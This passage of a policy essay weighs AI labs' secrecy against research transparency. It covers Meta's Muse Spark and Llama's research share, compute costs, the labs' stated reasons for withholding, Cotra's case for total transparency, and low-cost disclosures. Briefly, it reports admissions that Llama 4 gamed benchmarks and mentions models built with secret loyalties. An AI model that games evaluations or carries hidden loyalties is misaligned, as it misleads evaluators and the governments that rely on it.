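The timing is more informative. Llama's share was already falling before Meta withheld Muse Spark in April 2026, and most papers from early 2026 must describe experiments done before then. According to *Life After Llama*, Muse Spark was Meta's first model in a year, so Meta had no newer flagship to withhold in the meantime, and Llama was getting old. VentureBeat also reports that Llama 4 got mixed reviews and that there were eventually admissions of gaming benchmarks. Meanwhile, Alibaba's open-weight Qwen had reached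 62.1% of these papers.

A share can also fall while the number of papers grows. Outsiders almost certainly published more research with Llama in 2026 than in 2024. In the first half of 2026, 11,963 papers with several model families used Llama. Given Llama's share in 2024, matching that rate would have taken about 40,800 papers with several model families that year. Only about 65,300 such papers appeared in 2023, 2024 and 2025 combined, so 2024 can't have had that many unless the field shrank in 2025.

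This case therefore gives no evidence that keeping Muse Spark closed reduced outside research up to June 2026, and it suggests that researchers can switch when one open supplier falls behind. It can't show what they would have learned from Muse Spark's weights. Overlapping causes will also be hard to separate in later data. The Next Web's *Meta's Muse Spark is here* (2026) notes that Meta set up a new AI lab and rebuilt its model from scratch over the same period.

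Meta's return to open weights allows a second test, but papers that use the new model will take months to appear, so adoption can look slow at first. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, appeared in only 6.4% of the papers with several model families in early 2026, though Dunivin expects that share to rise as publications catch up. The Meta model's quality and licence will also affect how widely it is used. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Lambert (2026) ranks it behind the Chinese open model Kimi K3. He says the licence permits internal research but leaves it unclear whether people can safely use the model's outputs as training data.

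### Other causes of the losses

Several other changes could produce losses that look like effects of secrecy.

| Cause | What it could explain | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of compute | Outsiders don't rebuild frontier models | See whether they rebuild large models with published recipes |
| Researchers moving to labs | Fewer independent experts and papers | Follow the same people before and after they change jobs |
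| Faster model turnover | Studies of outdated or withdrawn models | Look at studies of open models, which researchers can keep |
| Publication delay | New papers about old models | Use the date of the experiment |
| Growth of the field | A smaller share for any one lab or model | Count papers as well as shares |

Compute is probably the main obstacle to rebuilding the largest models. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that training Claude Opus 4 took 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If each chip managed 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second and cost $3 an hour, repeating the training would take about 104 million chip-hours and cost about $310 million. Few universities could pay that even if Anthropic published the whole recipe. But they could try parts of the recipe on small models, so secrecy does limit their research.

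Publication delay may account for much of the gap reported in "Frontier Lag". Secrecy can't explain most of the gap in interpretability, because researchers could have used much better open models.

These causes can also reinforce secrecy. When a researcher joins a lab, outsiders lose an independent expert, but they lose much more if the lab then stops her from publishing.

### Do the labs' reasons fit what they withhold?

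Labs give four main reasons for withholding information: competition, misuse, security, and a wish not to speed up less careful developers. Each justifies withholding some things but not others.

Competition best explains why labs disclose less. They withhold details of their data, architecture and training methods, which rivals could use. Habibi also found that a model's lead over open models predicted whether its developer would keep it closed, while its absolute quality had almost no association once the lead was taken into account. If fear of misuse had been the main reason, we would expect absolute quality to matter more. But Habibi measured quality with MMLU, which is a poor measure of danger, and the models studied came out before any that labs considered as dangerous as Claude Mythos.

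Meta's October releases follow the same pattern. It opened a model that trailed the best open ones and kept its stronger Muse Wonder models closed. Concern about misuse could also explain this, since the stronger models are probably more dangerous.

Meta's stated reasons don't settle why its openness changed. In July 2025, Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* cited safety as a reason for caution about open releases. Thirteen months later, in *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg called balance of power "the foundation of safety" and argued for distributing superintelligence widely. AI had become more capable by then, so a growing fear of misuse can't explain why Meta became more open.

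The risk of misuse is a strong reason to withhold weights, since anyone who has them can try to train away the safeguards, but it is a poor reason to hide a parameter count. Knowing that a model has 2 trillion parameters doesn't help anyone make a virus or break into a network. Security doesn't justify hiding the count either, since a thief would learn little from it beyond the rough size of the file. A lab does have good security reasons to keep quiet about how it guards its weights and where its monitoring fails.

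An unflattering result usually doesn't help an attacker. If a lab finds that engineers learn less when they use its coding assistant, criminals gain nothing from knowing it. The exception is a result that reveals a working way around the safeguards, and the lab should fix that flaw before publishing. Concern for reputation explains the blocking of most unflattering research better than security does, including the comparisons that DeepMind reportedly held back in addition to embargoing strategic papers.

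A lab's wish not to speed up rivals is hard to distinguish from ordinary competition, because both are reasons to hide training methods. But a lab worried only about speed could publish a method once its rivals had caught up. By 2026, for example, publishing GPT-4's parameter count could hardly have sped anyone up.

Openness may also hurt closed companies less than they fear. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) estimates from OpenRouter traffic that use of closed models surged after DeepSeek released R1 openly. Open models still gained market share, so closed companies might have grown even faster without them. The finding is also about facing an open competitor, not about giving away one's own methods.

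### Could secrecy make AI safer?

If a careful lab publishes a better training method, less careful developers can use it too, and may reach a dangerous level of capability with less compute. Keeping the method secret gives the careful lab more time to work on safety before the others catch up. There is some evidence that publication speeds up other developers' progress. Several teams reproduced parts of R1's training within months, and the surge of activity Habibi found after LLaMA presumably included work on making models more capable.

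Secrecy helps safety only if the leading lab is more careful than its rivals, spends the extra time on safety, and can keep the secret. Rivals can hire the lab's employees or train on its models' outputs, a practice Zuckerberg defends. *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (Chan, 2026) reports that he wants to protect the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe." The best open-weight models are only about four months behind the best publicly available closed ones. Secrecy therefore can't be giving closed labs much more than a four-month lead over open developers, though it may also slow down closed labs that would otherwise copy one another.

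In *Total research transparency would be nice*, Cotra (2026) argues the opposite. She was responding to Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project for the United States and China to regulate frontier AI together. The plan would let outsiders see nearly everything an AI researcher can, including training code and architecture, and run the same experiments. The weights would stay secure, even from the researchers, and customer data would stay private.

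Cotra's main argument is that outsiders don't know in advance which facts will matter. For its pilot with four companies, METR had to ask questions with an obvious connection to the risk of misaligned AI, so it couldn't make an open-ended request such as "describe your training process in detail". Then, for months, only a small group inside METR could discuss the answers. When the group could talk to more people, considerations came up that it had missed.

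She also thinks transparency would make rules easier to enforce. Researchers at competing companies could spot violations and point them out, and a company would find it much harder to build secret loyalties into a model that governments rely on. She concedes that the plan would wipe out extremely valuable intellectual property and give up much of the American lead over China. She expects a more limited system based on auditing instead.

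The two cases conflict less than they seem. Cotra describes transparency under an agreement that lets countries ban dangerous work. Without one, a lab that published everything would hand its methods to rivals who could keep racing. Her argument is much stronger as a reason to seek such an agreement than as advice to a single lab. But her point about unexpected facts applies now, because a lab that discloses only the answers to approved questions will prevent outsiders from finding problems that nobody thought to ask about.

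### What labs could disclose at little cost

In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which California's governor requested, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) accept that transparency can conflict with privacy, security, trade secrets and innovation. But they believe the industry is "not at the Pareto frontier", meaning that companies could be more transparent without giving up any of these other goals. They argue that companies could publish facts their competitors already know, and that companies already have much of the useful information, so reporting it would be inexpensive.

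This is a judgement and not a measurement, but it is plausible. IBM disclosed enough to meet six indicators in the 2025 Transparency Index that no other company met, as Wan and colleagues found, though IBM has fewer frontier secrets to lose. The reasons discussed above suggest roughly this division:

| Item | Who else could use it | Cost of disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Exact version tested, settings and number of attempts | Almost nobody | Low |
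| Overlap between training data and tests | Almost nobody | Low, apart from embarrassment |
| Marked-up changes to safety frameworks | Almost nobody | Low |
| Most unflattering results | Competitors' marketing teams | Low for safety, higher for reputation |
| Parameter count | Rivals, to a small extent | Fairly low, and lower for old models |
| Raw chain of thought | Rivals who want to train on it | Real conflict |
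| Data filtering and training methods | Rivals, including careless ones | Real conflict |
| Weights of the most capable models | Rivals and attackers | Real conflict |
| Weapons-related test questions and unfixed flaws | Attackers | Real conflict |

For the last four, labs have options besides publication and secrecy. Bommasani and colleagues suggest giving commercially sensitive information to the government, if it can keep it secure, and warning affected companies about specific flaws before making them public. Labs could also follow the proposal for small analog models. If a lab built one with the same architecture as its flagship, interpretability researchers would know which design to study, but so would competitors.
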